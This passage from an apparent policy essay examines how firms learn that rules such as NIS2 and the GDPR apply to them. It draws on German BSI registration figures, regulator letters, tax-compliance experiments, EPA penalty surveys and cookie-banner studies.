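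Under Austria's new law, firms similarly register first, and then have until the end of September 2027 to submit a declaration about their own security. In November 2026 the Austrian Computer Society, one of the independent bodies under the law, held an information evening with a representative of the Federal Office and an experienced auditor (OCG, 2026). The programme included questions on whom the law covers and on the role of ISO 27001 certificates. But the invitation was for organisations that the law affects, so a firm that had never wondered about its status had no reason to attend.

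The auditors of company accounts could fill some of this gap. EU law generally requires medium-sized and large companies to have their accounts audited, and NIS2 mostly covers companies of that size, so most firms that overlook the directive probably see an auditor every year. Auditors consider whether a company has broken the law, but mainly to find out whether the breach could distort its accounts. A €50,000 fine is rarely large enough to do that at a company with a turnover of €20 million. Legislators could require auditors to ask whether a company has checked its status under NIS2, which would take a few minutes per client. The same question about the GDPR would miss most of the firms that need it, because small businesses such as hair salons rarely have audited accounts.

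## The view that regulators must tell firms directly

Suppliers, advisers, associations and auditors each fail to reach some firms, and none of them has the authority to decide whether a rule applies. A managing director who dislikes what a consultant says about NIS2 can dismiss it, perhaps correctly, as a sales pitch.

On this view, the regulator itself should write to the firms that a rule probably covers, keep a register of them, and offer a tool that any other firm can use to check whether the rule applies to it. Germany has tried parts of this for NIS2 since December 2025, and its figures allow a rough test.

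### What a letter from the regulator adds

Suppose a cybersecurity agency writes to a packaging-machine maker with 90 staff. The agency states the firm's sector and headcount from public records, explains that NIS2 generally covers machinery makers of that size, and asks the firm to register within six weeks or explain why it need not. The managing director learns that the rule exists, that it probably applies and what to do first.

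The request for an answer may be the most useful part of a regulator's letter. A manager who reads a general announcement can assume that it concerns other firms, such as power stations. To answer a letter, somebody at the firm has to compare the law with the firm's own facts. If nobody answers, the agency knows whom to contact again.

The experiment by Maass and colleagues supports this view. Messages to owners about their own websites worked well even though they came from researchers, who could not fine anyone. A regulator's letter should have more effect. But NIS2 requires far more than a quick repair, and in a US experiment with firms that had fallen behind on payroll taxes, letters from the tax agency were much less effective than visits.

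If regulators sent letters, each firm would still be responsible for judging its own status, and a firm that never received a letter could not use that as an excuse. This would therefore not be a return to the 2016 directive, under which public offices decided who was covered.

### Germany's first year under NIS2

The German law that implements NIS2 took effect on 6 December 2025 and gave organisations three months to register with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency. The law firm Heuking told clients in *NIS-2* (2026) that they had to determine for themselves whether the law covered them, because the BSI ran no automatic checks. The registration portal opened on 6 January 2026. The next day, two BSI officials gave a presentation on who the law covers, how the portal works and which questions were still open (Blok and Nissing, *#nis2know Kickoff*,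 2026).

Two weeks before the 6 March deadline, only 4,856 organisations had registered, according to heise's *Fines now possible*, while the government had expected around 30,000. Jeanne Dillschneider, the Green member of parliament who had asked the interior ministry for the registration figure, complained that nobody had a serious idea of how to enforce the law. By the deadline about 11,500 had registered, as Plate reports in *Douglas Adams would love NIS2*. More than half of these had registered in the final fortnight, so many organisations probably knew about the duty and put off registering.

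Some of the others may have got stuck in the procedure. A firm first needs a certificate from Elster, the online tax portal, which takes five to ten working days according to heise's *The clock is ticking*. It then must list its public internet addresses so the BSI can watch for attacks on them. The wholesalers' association BGA, in *NIS-2 richtlinie* (2026), also reported technical problems with the BSI's portal.

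Plate, a security consultant who heads a working group on critical infrastructure at the internet industry association eco, doubts that paperwork was the main obstacle. Many of the managing directors and IT managers Plate spoke with were still unsure which criteria applied to their business. But consultants meet firms that have at least started asking, so these conversations are weak evidence about firms that had never heard of the law.

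At the BSI's congress in May 2026, its official Manuel Bach said that almost half of German companies had not heard the term "NIS-2" at the end of 2025, as Scherschel reports in *21st BSI Security Congress*. Most German companies are too small for the directive to cover, so the share among covered firms was probably lower. Younes Ahmadzei, who had surveyed small and medium-sized firms for a bachelor's thesis, said at the same congress that many of them had begun to deal with NIS2 only in early 2026.

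Bach also knew of several firms that had deliberately not registered after talking to their lawyers. Bach compared NIS2 with tax, where a firm cannot decide for itself whether it is liable. The comparison is a good argument for direct contact, because local trade offices notify the tax office of new businesses and the tax office can then pursue those that file nothing. The BSI, by contrast, began by waiting for firms to come forward.

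### A second date, passed on through associations

At first the BSI said repeatedly that it would not yet penalise late registration, although the law allows fines of up to €500,000, according to *NIS2* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm SKW Schwarz. In June it wrote to business associations in a sharper tone, saying that it now expected every covered organisation to register by 31 July. According to the same note, organisations that were unsure whether the law covered them should collect their questions and send them in, and they would have six weeks to register if the BSI answered that it did.

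The letter went to associations, not to firms, and the message changed as others passed it on. Reed Smith wrote that 31 July was a firm expectation, not a formal extension. But SKW Schwarz announced a "new registration deadline" in its headline, and the IT blogger Born (2026), in *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz*, wrote that the BSI had extended the deadline. A firm that registered on 30 July could have thought it was on time when it was almost five months late and, strictly speaking, already liable to a fine.

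Intermediaries could also address particular kinds of firm, which the BSI's letter to all industries could not. DENIC, which runs the registry for German .de addresses, repeated the new date and linked to the BSI's online check. It also warned in *BSI registration under NIS 2* that companies providing domain name services to others may have to register. A small web host could recognise itself more easily in that warning than in the BSI's letter.

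It is hard to say how many firms registered because of the letter. About 450 firms a week registered between the March deadline and 1 July. The rate then fell to about 83 a week, which took the total from 19,058 on 1 July to 20,141 by the end of September, even though the date the BSI had set fell within those three months.

Any rush must therefore have come in June, but the figures for the end of May conflict. SCHUTZWERK's *NIS-2 Registration* (2026), a post by a security company, puts the total at about 18,500 but also describes it as only about half of roughly 30,000. If 18,500 is right, fewer than 600 organisations registered in June and the letter had little effect. If the total was nearer 15,000, about 4,000 registered in June and the letter looks much more effective.

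Since then the BSI has moved closer to what advocates of direct contact want. Löw (2026) reports in *Ein Jahr NIS-2* that it now contacts individual organisations it thinks should have registered, and that it has taken the first steps towards fining some of them. From 2027 the BSI will also use its portal to ask each new registrant when the law began to apply to it.

That question will expose firms that stalled, but it could also discourage honest latecomers from registering. A managing director who discovers in spring 2027 that the company should have registered a year earlier will have to admit the breach on the form, give a false date or stay silent. A promise not to fine firms that come forward before the BSI contacts them would remove most of the temptation to lie or stay silent.

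### How many firms are missing

If the official estimate of about 29,500 covered organisations is right, nearly a third had not registered by the end of September. In August the interior ministry disputed that registrations were far behind what it should expect. Born reports that the figure in the draft law, 29,850, was only an estimate by the Federal Statistical Office from data for 2019 to 2022.

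The number of missing organisations depends heavily on the estimate. Apart from 29,500, the totals in this table are invented.

| If the law covers | Missing on 6 March | Missing on 1 July | Missing at the end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 organisations | 48% | 13% | 8% (1,859) |
| 25,000 | 54% | 24% | 19% (4,859) |
| 29,500 | 61% | 35% | 32% (9,359) |
| 35,000 | 67% | 46% | 42% (14,859) |

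If an estimate is a third too high, thousands of firms can appear to be breaking the law when only a few are. The ministry would be right to call that a statistical problem. But old data can also make an estimate too low. Prices have risen a good deal since 2019, so more firms with fewer than 50 staff should now exceed the directive's financial thresholds. The SKW Schwarz lawyers think the true number is probably well above 30,000, though they also sell advice to firms worried about being covered.

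The ministry had a reason to play the gap down, because the opposition was blaming the minister for it. The BSI, which reports to the same ministry, acted as if the gap were real. It told associations that registrations were overdue, and it would hardly have started looking for missing organisations if it believed that nearly all had registered.

The register may also include companies that the rule doesn't cover. Plate says some registered as a precaution, despite good reasons to doubt that they had to. If one in twenty registered organisations were not covered, the number that were would fall to about 19,100, and the missing share under the official estimate would rise from 32% to 35%.

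The slowdown in registrations after July does not settle the dispute. They would level off if almost every covered organisation had registered, but also if those that knew about the law had registered and 9,000 others still did not know about it.

The BSI could learn more by drawing 500 firms at random from those with 50 or more staff in the listed sectors and checking by hand which ones the law covers. If the law covered 300 and 200 of those had registered, about a third of the covered firms would be unregistered. This figure would not depend on the statistical office's estimate. The check would miss firms that are covered only because of a side activity, so it would probably understate the number of unregistered firms.

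The Austrian estimate of 4,000 covered firms is open to similar doubt. During the debate on the law, a speaker in the Austrian Parliament objected that nobody could seriously say how many businesses it would affect in each sector or province.

### What a self-check can answer

The BSI's online check had more than 560,000 visits by the time Löw wrote, about 19 for every organisation in the official estimate. The count may include consultants checking for several clients and managers checking more than once, so it doesn't show how many firms used the check. A better measure would be how many visits ended with the result that the law probably applies, compared with how many organisations then registered.

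A tool like this can still do a lot to help firms learn whether a rule covers them. A manager who reads that NIS2 covers "manufacturing" may not know whether that includes the firm's own products, and the directive relies on an official list of industries that few managers have seen. The list includes makers of lamps and household appliances, which most people would not associate with critical infrastructure. With the tool, a manager who picks the right product from a menu and enters the number of staff gets an answer without reading the law.

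A tool works less well when the facts are unusual. Suppose a furniture maker with 80 staff has solar panels on its roof and sells the surplus electricity to the grid. NIS2 lists electricity producers but not furniture makers, and its size threshold applies to the whole company, so the firm could be in scope as an energy producer. German law lets a firm disregard "negligible" activities, which would probably exempt the furniture maker. But DLA Piper's *NIS 2 Directive Transposed in Germany* (2026) notes that there is no official guidance on what counts as negligible, so a tool has no defined test to apply.

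The furniture maker also has to think of the panels. A tool that asks only for the firm's main industry will give the wrong result, but asking about every activity that might count makes the tool long, and managers may give up halfway. SKW Schwarz gives other examples from its practice that few managers would volunteer, such as a housing association that supplies its tenants with internet access, which may be in scope whatever its size, or an online shop that lets other companies sell through it.

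The result of the BSI's check is not binding, as DENIC notes. A firm that answers honestly and gets a result saying it isn't covered could still be covered, so a cautious firm will also ask a lawyer. A regulator can hardly promise more, because the result's accuracy depends on the firm's answers. SKW Schwarz offers its own free check alongside paid help, and those results don't bind the BSI either.

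A regulator's main advantage over a law firm is that it can answer an individual question with authority. The BSI's offer to reply to unclear cases comes closest to this, and it probably matters more to the furniture maker than the tool does. But the offer and the tool help only if a manager has heard of NIS2 and checks whether it applies, so advocates of direct contact also want the regulator to write first.

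### Finding the firms to write to

A regulator needs a list of firms before it can write to them, and self-identification spares it from making one. Belgium went further than Germany in seeking out firms. Its registration deadline was 18 March 2025, a year before Germany's, and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium planned to use information it holds as a federal agency to find and approach organisations that had not registered, according to CMS's *NIS2 registration deadline is here. Have you made your assessment?* (2025). Registrants must give their number in the national business register. The agency could therefore search that register for firms of the right size and sector, remove those already registered, and write to the rest.

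But a business register records a company's main activity. A list compiled from one would include the maker of packaging machines and miss the furniture maker with solar panels and the subsidiary that runs computers for its group. The firms it missed would be the least likely to work out their status alone, and so would most need to be told.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the search finds 30,000 firms, of which the law covers 24,000, and misses another 6,000 covered firms. The letters would reach 80% of the firms the law covers and needlessly worry 6,000 firms it does not cover. Postage would cost little, but if one recipient in five sent a question that took an official an hour to answer, the replies would take 6,000 hours, or nearly four officials working for a year. This workload may be why the BSI asked organisations to collect their questions before sending them in.

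Employing four officials costs little compared with what firms spend on working out their status separately. If each of the 30,000 firms would otherwise have paid a lawyer for two hours, the letters would save far more time than officials would spend on them. A fairer objection is that specialists in this field are scarce, and a small agency may prefer that they investigate attacks.

Financial regulators have found another way to compile a list. DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, applies to banks and other financial institutions, which supervisors already know from their licences. Those institutions have had to tell BaFin, the German financial supervisor, who their relevant IT suppliers are. BaFin can extend its supervision to a supplier if it suspects serious failings. Plate describes compliance as widespread and credits this close supervision.

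The comparison makes BaFin look better than it should, because banks had large compliance departments long before DORA. Still, the method could work for NIS2. If a hospital had to name the companies that run its computers as part of its registration, the BSI would learn of IT firms that a search by industry would miss. It would also have a better reason to write to them, since it would know at least one service they provide.

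It is easier to notify firms directly about the UK's data protection fee. In November 2019 the ICO began writing to all companies on the national company register to remind them of the fee. Almost any company that trades uses personal data, so the same letter could go to every company and be right for most of them. A similar letter about NIS2 would be wrong for nearly all of them, and firms would soon start ignoring the regulator's letters.

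It is less clear how much the ICO's letters achieved. Its 2021 survey of non-payers could not include firms that had paid after receiving a letter. Many of the small firms surveyed had never heard of the ICO, even though it had started writing to companies more than a year earlier. The campaign would also have missed sole traders, who are not on the company register. To measure the letters' effect, the ICO would have to write to companies in random order and compare payments between those it had contacted and those still waiting.

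### Letters that firms ignore or distrust

A regulator's letter can reach the right address without reaching anyone who will act on it. The address may belong to a registered office that only forwards post, or to an accountant who files the letter. A letter also does little to change the mind of a managing director who has already decided with a lawyer not to register. But it does stop the firm from claiming that it didn't know about the rule, which could matter if the regulator later imposes a fine.

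Fraud is a bigger problem for cybersecurity rules than for most others, because security training teaches staff to distrust unexpected messages that set a deadline, threaten a penalty and ask the reader to log in. A genuine reminder about NIS2 does all of this, and staff at more careful firms are more likely to delete it.

Criminals could also send firms forged letters with the BSI's letterhead and a link to a fake registration portal. The genuine form asks for contact details and the firm's public internet addresses, so criminals could use a fake one to collect information that would help them plan an attack. Or they could simply demand a registration fee.

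A regulator can reduce the risk from fake letters by leaving links out of its own and asking firms to find the portal themselves, or to call a number printed on its website. It could also use a channel that is harder for criminals to copy. German firms already need an Elster certificate to register, so the authorities could send the notice to the tax portal account where a company receives its tax assessments. Many small and medium-sized firms leave that account to their tax adviser, though, so they might see the notice only if the adviser passed it on.

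## Does news of a penalty spread by itself or through intermediaries?

Other firms can learn from a fine only if they hear about it. The news might spread by itself, through newspapers, the trade press and talk between neighbours, or it might spread through an intermediary who deals with many firms, such as an accountant. Researchers have compared these routes mostly in pollution control and tax, and more recently on websites.

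### How much of the news gets through

In 2000 the EPA announced several completed cases against polluters. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) tested whether other businesses in the same industry had noticed eight of the announcements. One concerned the vice-president of a Denver electroplating company who let metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. In another, a steel company settled for a $9 million penalty. The researchers telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at a random sample of facilities in each industry, usually in the same state. People at 233 facilities took part, 80% of those contacted. About 70% of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

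Of these people, 89% remembered at least one recent fine on another company, 64% remembered a fine on an individual manager and 31% remembered a prison sentence. But when the interviewer described the offence that the EPA had publicised in their own industry, only 42% recognised it. The true share may be lower, since only 61% of those who said they knew the case thought they could remember the penalty. People who spent more of their time on environmental work were more likely to recognise the case, so general managers or owners would probably have recognised it less often.

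Patchy press coverage may explain part of this. Thornton and colleagues checked coverage of 40 EPA press releases and found that ten led to 16 or more news stories each, while 14 led to six or fewer. Wide coverage seemed to require a fine of more than $4 million or a prison term of more than 41 months. The town's newspaper reported a far smaller penalty against the poultry plant in Johnson's study, probably because the story was local. So news of an ordinary penalty can spread by itself within a town, but it seldom reaches a whole industry.

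The managers had a rough impression of enforcement but remembered few facts. The median respondent could think of eight fines on companies across the United States in the past year or two, although 31 companies had been fined in Louisiana alone in a single year. When asked to guess the fine in their own industry's case, 68% of those who gave a figure were too low by about a factor of ten. However, they thought detection was likely, with the median respondent estimating a 70% chance that a company committing such an offence would be discovered.

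### Penalties as reminders and reassurance

Although the respondents knew few details, 63% said that news of a fine or prison sentence elsewhere in their industry had at some time led them to act. Most often they had reviewed their existing environmental programme (57%). Fewer had changed their management plans (35%) or installed new equipment (32%). Thornton and colleagues roughly estimated that 10% to 20% had responded to the particular case the EPA publicised.

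The survey gives little support to the deterrence model, in which news of a penalty works by raising the risk that managers perceive. Managers who knew of more penalties did not generally rate the risks higher, although those who could describe specific cases did think a fine more likely once the authorities had found an offence. Managers who rated detection and fines as likely were no more likely to have acted than the others. But those who could describe a specific case were much more likely to have acted, so the news seems to have had an effect without noticeably increasing managers' fear of penalties.

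Thornton and colleagues explain this by arguing that penalties have two other functions, the first of which is to remind firms to check that they are complying. Suppose a paint factory requires somebody to check the drain valves every Friday, but the employee who did it left in the spring and nobody took over. The manager reads that a competitor has paid a fine for a leak, opens the log and finds that the last entry is from April. The news prompted the manager to look at the log, even though the manager always meant to comply and may not think a fine is any more likely than before.

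The second function of penalty news is to reassure firms that comply. A factory owner who has paid for filters wants to know that rivals cannot save money by doing without them. Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as somebody caught and punished the 5%. The respondents' comments fit this. They often described offenders with contempt, and 85% thought the actual penalty in their industry's case was reasonable when the interviewer told them what it was.

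Reassurance matters only to firms that already comply, so it can't teach a firm that a rule covers it, but the reminder sometimes can. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a well-meaning firm will occasionally learn from news of a case that it is breaking a rule it had misread or never heard of. We can't tell from the survey how often this happens. Some of the 32% that installed equipment may have learned of a duty from the news, but others may have known about the problem for years.

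The researchers also describe firms that comply without news of penalties. A firm in a country with a long record of enforcement may assume that any rule has penalties behind it and begin to comply on learning that the rule applies, just as a driver in a strange city obeys speed limit signs without hearing of anyone's speeding ticket. Such a firm only needs somebody to tell it about the rule. The German website owners in the experiment by Maass and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, since many repaired their sites after a message that cited the GDPR without mentioning fines.

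The survey has weaknesses that could hide a real effect of fear. It recorded what managers thought about risk at the time of the interview, but covered any action they had ever taken in response to news of a penalty. A manager who bought new pumps out of fear in 1996 might have felt safe by the time of the call. The risk questions also concerned an imaginary offender, and a careful manager can believe that a cheat will get caught without worrying about their own plant.

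By then the United States had enforced its environmental laws seriously for more than 25 years. Thornton and colleagues say their results have little bearing on the early stages of a regulatory programme, when news of penalties may add more. NIS2 and the AI Act are at that stage, so firms may learn more from the first fines under these laws than US polluters learned from one more penalty after many others.

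### Who passes on news of an inspection

Thornton and colleagues did not ask managers from whom they had heard about the fines. Tax authorities are better able to trace how such news spreads, because their files show which businesses use the same accountant, share a postcode or trade with each other.

Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2020), in *Heard it through the grapevine*, ran an experiment with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on 12,172 employers. An algorithm had flagged all of them as at some risk of falling behind on payroll taxes and the income tax they withhold from wages. The researchers randomly assigned 4,209 employers to a visit from an IRS officer, 4,069 to a letter and 3,894 to neither. The IRS made the visits and sent the letters in January 2015, and firms that the algorithm flagged again after three months got a second visit or letter.

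A visit raised a firm's payment by an average of $3,686 in the following quarter. The effect shrank to $1,652 by the fourth quarter. Letters did not raise the average payment, although they made firms three percentage points more likely to pay something in the first quarter.

The visits also affected businesses that no officer had visited. On average, each firm in the experiment shared its accountant or other tax preparer with 23 other firms. Four quarters after a visit, the preparer's other clients each paid $243 more in tax, or about $5,600 across 23 firms. That was more than three times what the visited firm added in that quarter. Over the whole year, the other clients together paid 1.2 times as much extra tax as the visited firms did.

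Boning and colleagues found no reliable effect on the other clients in the first two quarters. This delay supports the idea that preparers spread the news, because many preparers probably speak to a small client only a few times a year. Preparers may also have become more careful with every client's paperwork, so that clients paid more without being told why.

The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), reported that visits raised payments by 276%, letters raised them by 34% for one quarter, and the preparer's other clients paid 2% more in the quarter after a visit. The percentages are so large because the researchers added one dollar to every payment before taking its logarithm, so that they could include firms that had paid nothing. A firm that went from zero to $3,000 therefore counted as a rise of about 300,000%. By comparison,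 $3,686 is about 35% of what the visited firms had paid in the quarter before the visit.

The 2% was also barely distinguishable from chance, and in the earlier version the total effect on other clients was 13% of the direct effect, not 120%. In both versions, the preparer's other clients paid more, and letters had no such effect.

The earlier version also reports that a visit to one firm had no detectable effect on the other employers in its postcode, an average of 659, or on the other clients of its tax preparation company, taken as a group. The news seems to have spread through the individual preparer who handled the visited firm's returns. Subsidiaries of visited companies paid less than before, perhaps because the parent took cash from them to settle its own bill, but only 49 companies in the experiment had subsidiaries.

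Nobody announces IRS visits, however, so the press could not have carried the news. The press releases Johnson studied did reach local newspapers, and nearby workplaces improved. A regulator that keeps its enforcement quiet probably depends on professionals to spread word of it, whereas one that publicises its cases can also reach firms through the press.

The letters' lack of effect on other firms is harder to explain. The IRS sent a copy to any representative a firm had formally appointed, so some of the professionals best placed to warn other clients received the letter. They may have seen it as routine. An officer's visit makes a better story and is better evidence that the IRS is paying attention. A visit cost the IRS about $220 and a letter about $4, so a regulator on a tight budget will prefer letters, but it should expect them to work only on the firms that receive them.

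An experiment in Uganda shows that letters can travel further when the recipient has a reason to pass them on. When one business registered for value-added tax there sells to another, both must report the transaction. If the seller reports a smaller amount than the buyer, one of the reports is wrong.

Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, found 1,235 pairs of businesses with such gaps. In 2018 the Uganda Revenue Authority wrote to the seller, the buyer, both or neither, again at random. The letter listed up to three gaps, asked the firm to correct its returns and mentioned fines and prosecution. In pairs where at least one firm got a letter, firms later corrected 23.8% of the listed gaps, compared with 1.6% in pairs where neither did.

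When only the buyer got the letter, sellers still corrected 9.2% of the gaps, compared with 1.4% when neither side got one. The buyers must have told them, and had good reason to, because a seller who leaves out a sale makes the buyer's claim for a tax credit look false. Of the buyers who contacted the authority after only they got a letter, 79% blamed the seller for the gap. When only the seller got the letter, sellers had little reason to alert their buyers, and buyers' corrections barely rose.

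The message did not spread much beyond the pair. Sellers corrected some gaps with their other customers, but almost only when both members of the original pair had received letters, and the researchers found no lasting change in what sellers reported about those other customers. Many sellers also offset the added sales by declaring fewer sales to consumers, which the authority could not check. Tax rose by an average of $13 per seller for each month listed. The buyers had passed on a demand to make two sets of records match, and that is mostly what the sellers did. This resembles the "paper compliance" that privacy professionals see in data processing contracts.

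Word of mouth alone can spread news of enforcement effectively among households. Drago, Mengel and Traxler (2019), in *Compliance Behavior in Networks*, studied letters to more than 50,000 Austrian households suspected of not paying the television licence fee. Neighbours who received no letter also became more likely to register and pay, and the total effect on them was about as large as the effect on the recipients. People could not see each other's post or payments, so they must have talked. In a separate survey, almost two-thirds of respondents said they would warn a neighbour if they received a letter indicating a possible inspection.

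The Austrian researchers treated households as linked if they lived within 50 metres of each other, and the effect disappeared when they raised that limit beyond 500 metres. American postcodes cover far larger areas, so the IRS experiment could have missed talk between businesses on the same street. Boning and colleagues also tried a finer postcode that covers a few blocks, but the results were too erratic to show whether this had happened.

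The two cases also differ in what neighbours could learn. Almost every Austrian household has a television or radio, so a letter to one household is nearly always relevant to the next. A bicycle shop learns very little from the payroll arrears of the bakery beside it, and the baker may prefer not to mention them. By the same reasoning, word of mouth should work better for the GDPR than for NIS2, which covers far fewer firms.

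### Reject buttons and regulators

The longest record for the GDPR itself comes from cookie banners. Dimova and colleagues tracked the 2,479 websites in their sample that had a banner throughout, and found that the share with a reject button rose from about 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024. The steepest rises came during 2022 and between December 2023 and September 2024.

They then compared 23 countries; the table shows eight of them. They counted 287 cases about cookies in noyb's public wiki of data protection decisions and took a list of official guidance on banners from a noyb report.

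| Country | Sites with a banner throughout | With a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Fines in those cases | First guidance listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 66 | 60.6% | 15 | none listed | 2020 |
| Austria | 99 | 44.4% | 19 | none listed | 2023 |
| Spain | 148 | 43.2% | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019 |
| Slovakia | 124 | 42.7% | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| France | 81 | 42.0% | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 |
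| Sweden | 109 | 26.6% | 9 | €7.0 million | none listed |
| Poland | 163 | 20.2% | 2 | €40,000 | none listed |
| Lithuania | 92 | 14.1% | none listed | none listed | none listed |

Countries with more cases tended to have more reject buttons, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation with guidance was stronger, at 0.62. By September 2024, the average rate of reject buttons was 38% in the 13 countries with some guidance listed and 24% in the other ten. Denmark and Austria had the highest rates but no listed fines. If site owners learned mainly from news of fines, these countries should not have had higher rates than France, whose authority had imposed by far the largest total in fines.

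The timing in France suggests that the fine led sites to add reject buttons, whereas the comparison between countries suggests that guidance did. Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in reject buttons on French sites after the CNIL, the French authority, issued its recommendation on cookies, or after its grace period ended in March 2021. The jump came after the CNIL penalised Google and Meta on 31 December 2021. By March 2022, 16.08% more French sites had a reject button, and a further 21.69% added one by September.

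Both could be right if guidance mattered mainly after a penalty gave it weight. A web designer in Lyon might have known about the recommendation for a year, then used the Google case to persuade clients to pay for the change. Google may also have spread the message itself. It announced a new banner in April 2022, and anyone who used its sites could then see what an acceptable banner looked like. Some French site owners probably copied it without reading about the case.

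News seems to have reached Slovakia from abroad, since the country had no listed cases or guidance yet ended level with Spain. Dimova and colleagues suggest a spillover from other countries. That would be surprising, because the privacy professionals whom noyb surveyed gave foreign decisions about half as much weight as domestic ones. Alternatively, the wiki may have missed Slovak cases. The Slovak authority imposes many fines, though these may not concern cookies. Slovenia also had no listed cases or guidance, but only 17.7% of its sites had a reject option.

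These correlations rest on 23 countries, and the one for cases is only just statistically significant. A country with an active regulator may also have customers who complain more, larger websites, or owners who already cared about privacy. Some of the guidance, including Austria's and Belgium's, dates from 2023, when the rise was already under way. The number of sites in each country is also small, with Denmark's 60.6% representing 40 of 66 websites.

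The software missed about a third of the banners that lacked a reject button, and the archives recorded the pages from the United States, where some sites show fewer banners. These errors should affect the trend less than the exact percentages, since they were present in every year. They could still distort a comparison between countries if the archives captured some countries' banners better than others.

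The study attributes the clearest effect to a CNIL decision, and one of its five authors, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL, which has an interest in the finding that regulators matter. But the evidence comes from public archives and can be checked, and the study also reports no visible response to the CNIL's own recommendation. The link between the 2022 rise and the Google case is less certain than the rise itself, because noyb was filing hundreds of complaints about banners in the same period.

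### What consent platforms contributed

Dimova and colleagues found that consent platforms contributed little to the spread of banners with a reject button after the Google case. They had expected the platforms to move together towards such banners. The platforms seemed well placed to pass on news of a penalty, because about 40% of the sites in the sample used one by 2024 and a platform can write to all its customers on the day a regulator issues a decision.

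The main evidence against consent platforms having driven the change is that reject buttons spread in a similar way on sites with and without a platform. If platforms had driven it, their customers should have added the buttons earlier or faster. Nor did nearly all of a large platform's customers switch at once, as they would have if the platform had stopped supporting banners without a reject button. In 2024 only 55% of banners from Cookiebot, the most widely used platform, had a reject button. The platforms' incentives may explain this, since some sell tools for raising the share of visitors who click "accept".

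The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A platform could have emailed its customers about the Google case and left each one to decide, and the scan would have recorded any resulting changes as the owners' own. Requiring nearly all customers to switch at once is also a strict test of whether a platform had any influence. The rate was 27% among banners that owners had built without a platform, half of Cookiebot's rate, and Cookiebot's largest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general rise. Perhaps Cookiebot informed its customers well, had better default settings, or attracted owners who already wanted to comply. But only 13% of sites using the free tool Cookies Consent had a reject button, so owners did not learn what the law requires just by installing a banner.

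A campaign by the privacy group noyb is a clearer case of owners learning from an outsider. Before filing anything with the authorities, noyb complained in May 2021 to the owners of 500 websites that used the platform OneTrust. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. Among all the OneTrust banners that Dimova and colleagues could see, the share with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. OneTrust had been in touch with these customers all along, but many acted only when noyb wrote to them about their own site and threatened a complaint.

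### Firms that none of the studies observed

When researchers could trace news of enforcement from one business to another, it mostly went through someone with a reason to pass it on. A tax preparer wants to keep clients out of trouble, and a Ugandan buyer wants to clear its own name. Without such a person, the news depends on the press, which ignores most penalties. This is good evidence that intermediaries spread news of enforcement, but weaker evidence that they tell firms about rules the firms have never heard of, because almost every business in these studies already knew the rule applied.

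The American employers were already filing payroll tax returns. The Ugandan businesses had registered for value-added tax, so the data exclude traders who should have registered but had not. The cookie trend covers only sites that already had a banner in 2018, so their owners had reacted to the law in some way before the count began. Dimova and colleagues detected no banner in 2024 on 64% of the sites in their full sample. Some of those sites had a banner that the software missed, and others didn't need one. The rest probably include sites whose owners had not realised that the law applied to them, but the scan can't separate these groups.

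Thornton and colleagues may have come closest to reaching such firms. They searched telephone directories as well as the EPA's database, so they could have called plants that the agency did not know about. But they asked to speak to the person responsible for environmental compliance, and a plant that had missed the rules altogether probably would not have had one. They did not ask whether respondents had ever learned from a penalty that a rule covered their plant.

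The missing firms could change the results in either direction. These studies may understate how much an uninformed firm would learn from news of a competitor's fine, because firms that already know a rule have little left to learn. But the studies probably overstate how many uninformed firms the news would reach, because firms that know a rule pay more attention to stories about it and are more likely to have an adviser who follows the subject. The tax preparers' success may also be hard to repeat for data protection, which, unlike payroll tax, is not part of their daily work.

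## Are firms that do not comply ignorant or unwilling?

Studies of enforcement mostly miss firms that have never heard of a rule. Regulators come across such firms only when something is missing, such as a registration or a published audit, and that does not show why the firm did nothing.

Suppose two recruitment agencies in New York both use software that ranks job applicants, and neither has published the yearly bias audit that city law may require. One owner has never heard of the law. The other has read it with a lawyer and is waiting to see whether anybody gets fined. A letter, a customer's contract or a trade association's newsletter could change what the first owner does, but the second already knows about the law and would pay more attention to a fine on a similar agency. A regulator who misjudges which kind of owner is more common will either send leaflets to people who have read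 the law or punish people who would have complied if they had known about it.

### Three kinds of violator

In a 1984 essay, the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three ways of seeing a firm that breaks a rule. An amoral calculator breaks the rule because doing so is profitable. A political citizen usually obeys the law but resists rules that seem unreasonable, as a publican might object to new floor tiles. An organisationally incompetent firm means to comply but fails through bad management. Kagan and Scholz thought that inspectors should act like police officers towards calculators, like consultants towards incompetent firms, and like politicians towards political citizens, whose complaints may be justified.

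The expected-penalty model applies only to firms that decide whether to comply by weighing the likely penalty against the gain from breaking the rule. Raising the fine may even backfire with a firm that objects to the rule, because it will take the increase as further proof that the regulator is unreasonable.

Incompetence is too broad a category for technology rules. It includes firms that have not heard of the rule, firms that wrongly think they are exempt, and firms that know their duties but have nobody to carry them out. Information can help the first two but does little for the third. The associations interviewed for STAR II thought small firms lacked time, money and expertise more than awareness.

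In a 2001 study of Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules, Søren Winter and Peter May examined both awareness and motives. They found that a sense of duty and the opinions of other people influenced compliance as much as fear of penalties did, and that awareness of the rules was also critical. A farmer who fears fines and wants to protect the local stream may still break a rule on spreading manure if nobody has explained it. However, Danish farmers presumably know that environmental law applies to farms, so the study is better evidence for the importance of knowing what a rule requires than of knowing that it applies.

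### What small and large firms fear

Kagan later helped test how well the calculator describes real firms. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Ohio and Washington state, to follow up their survey on how many managers had noticed the EPA's penalties.

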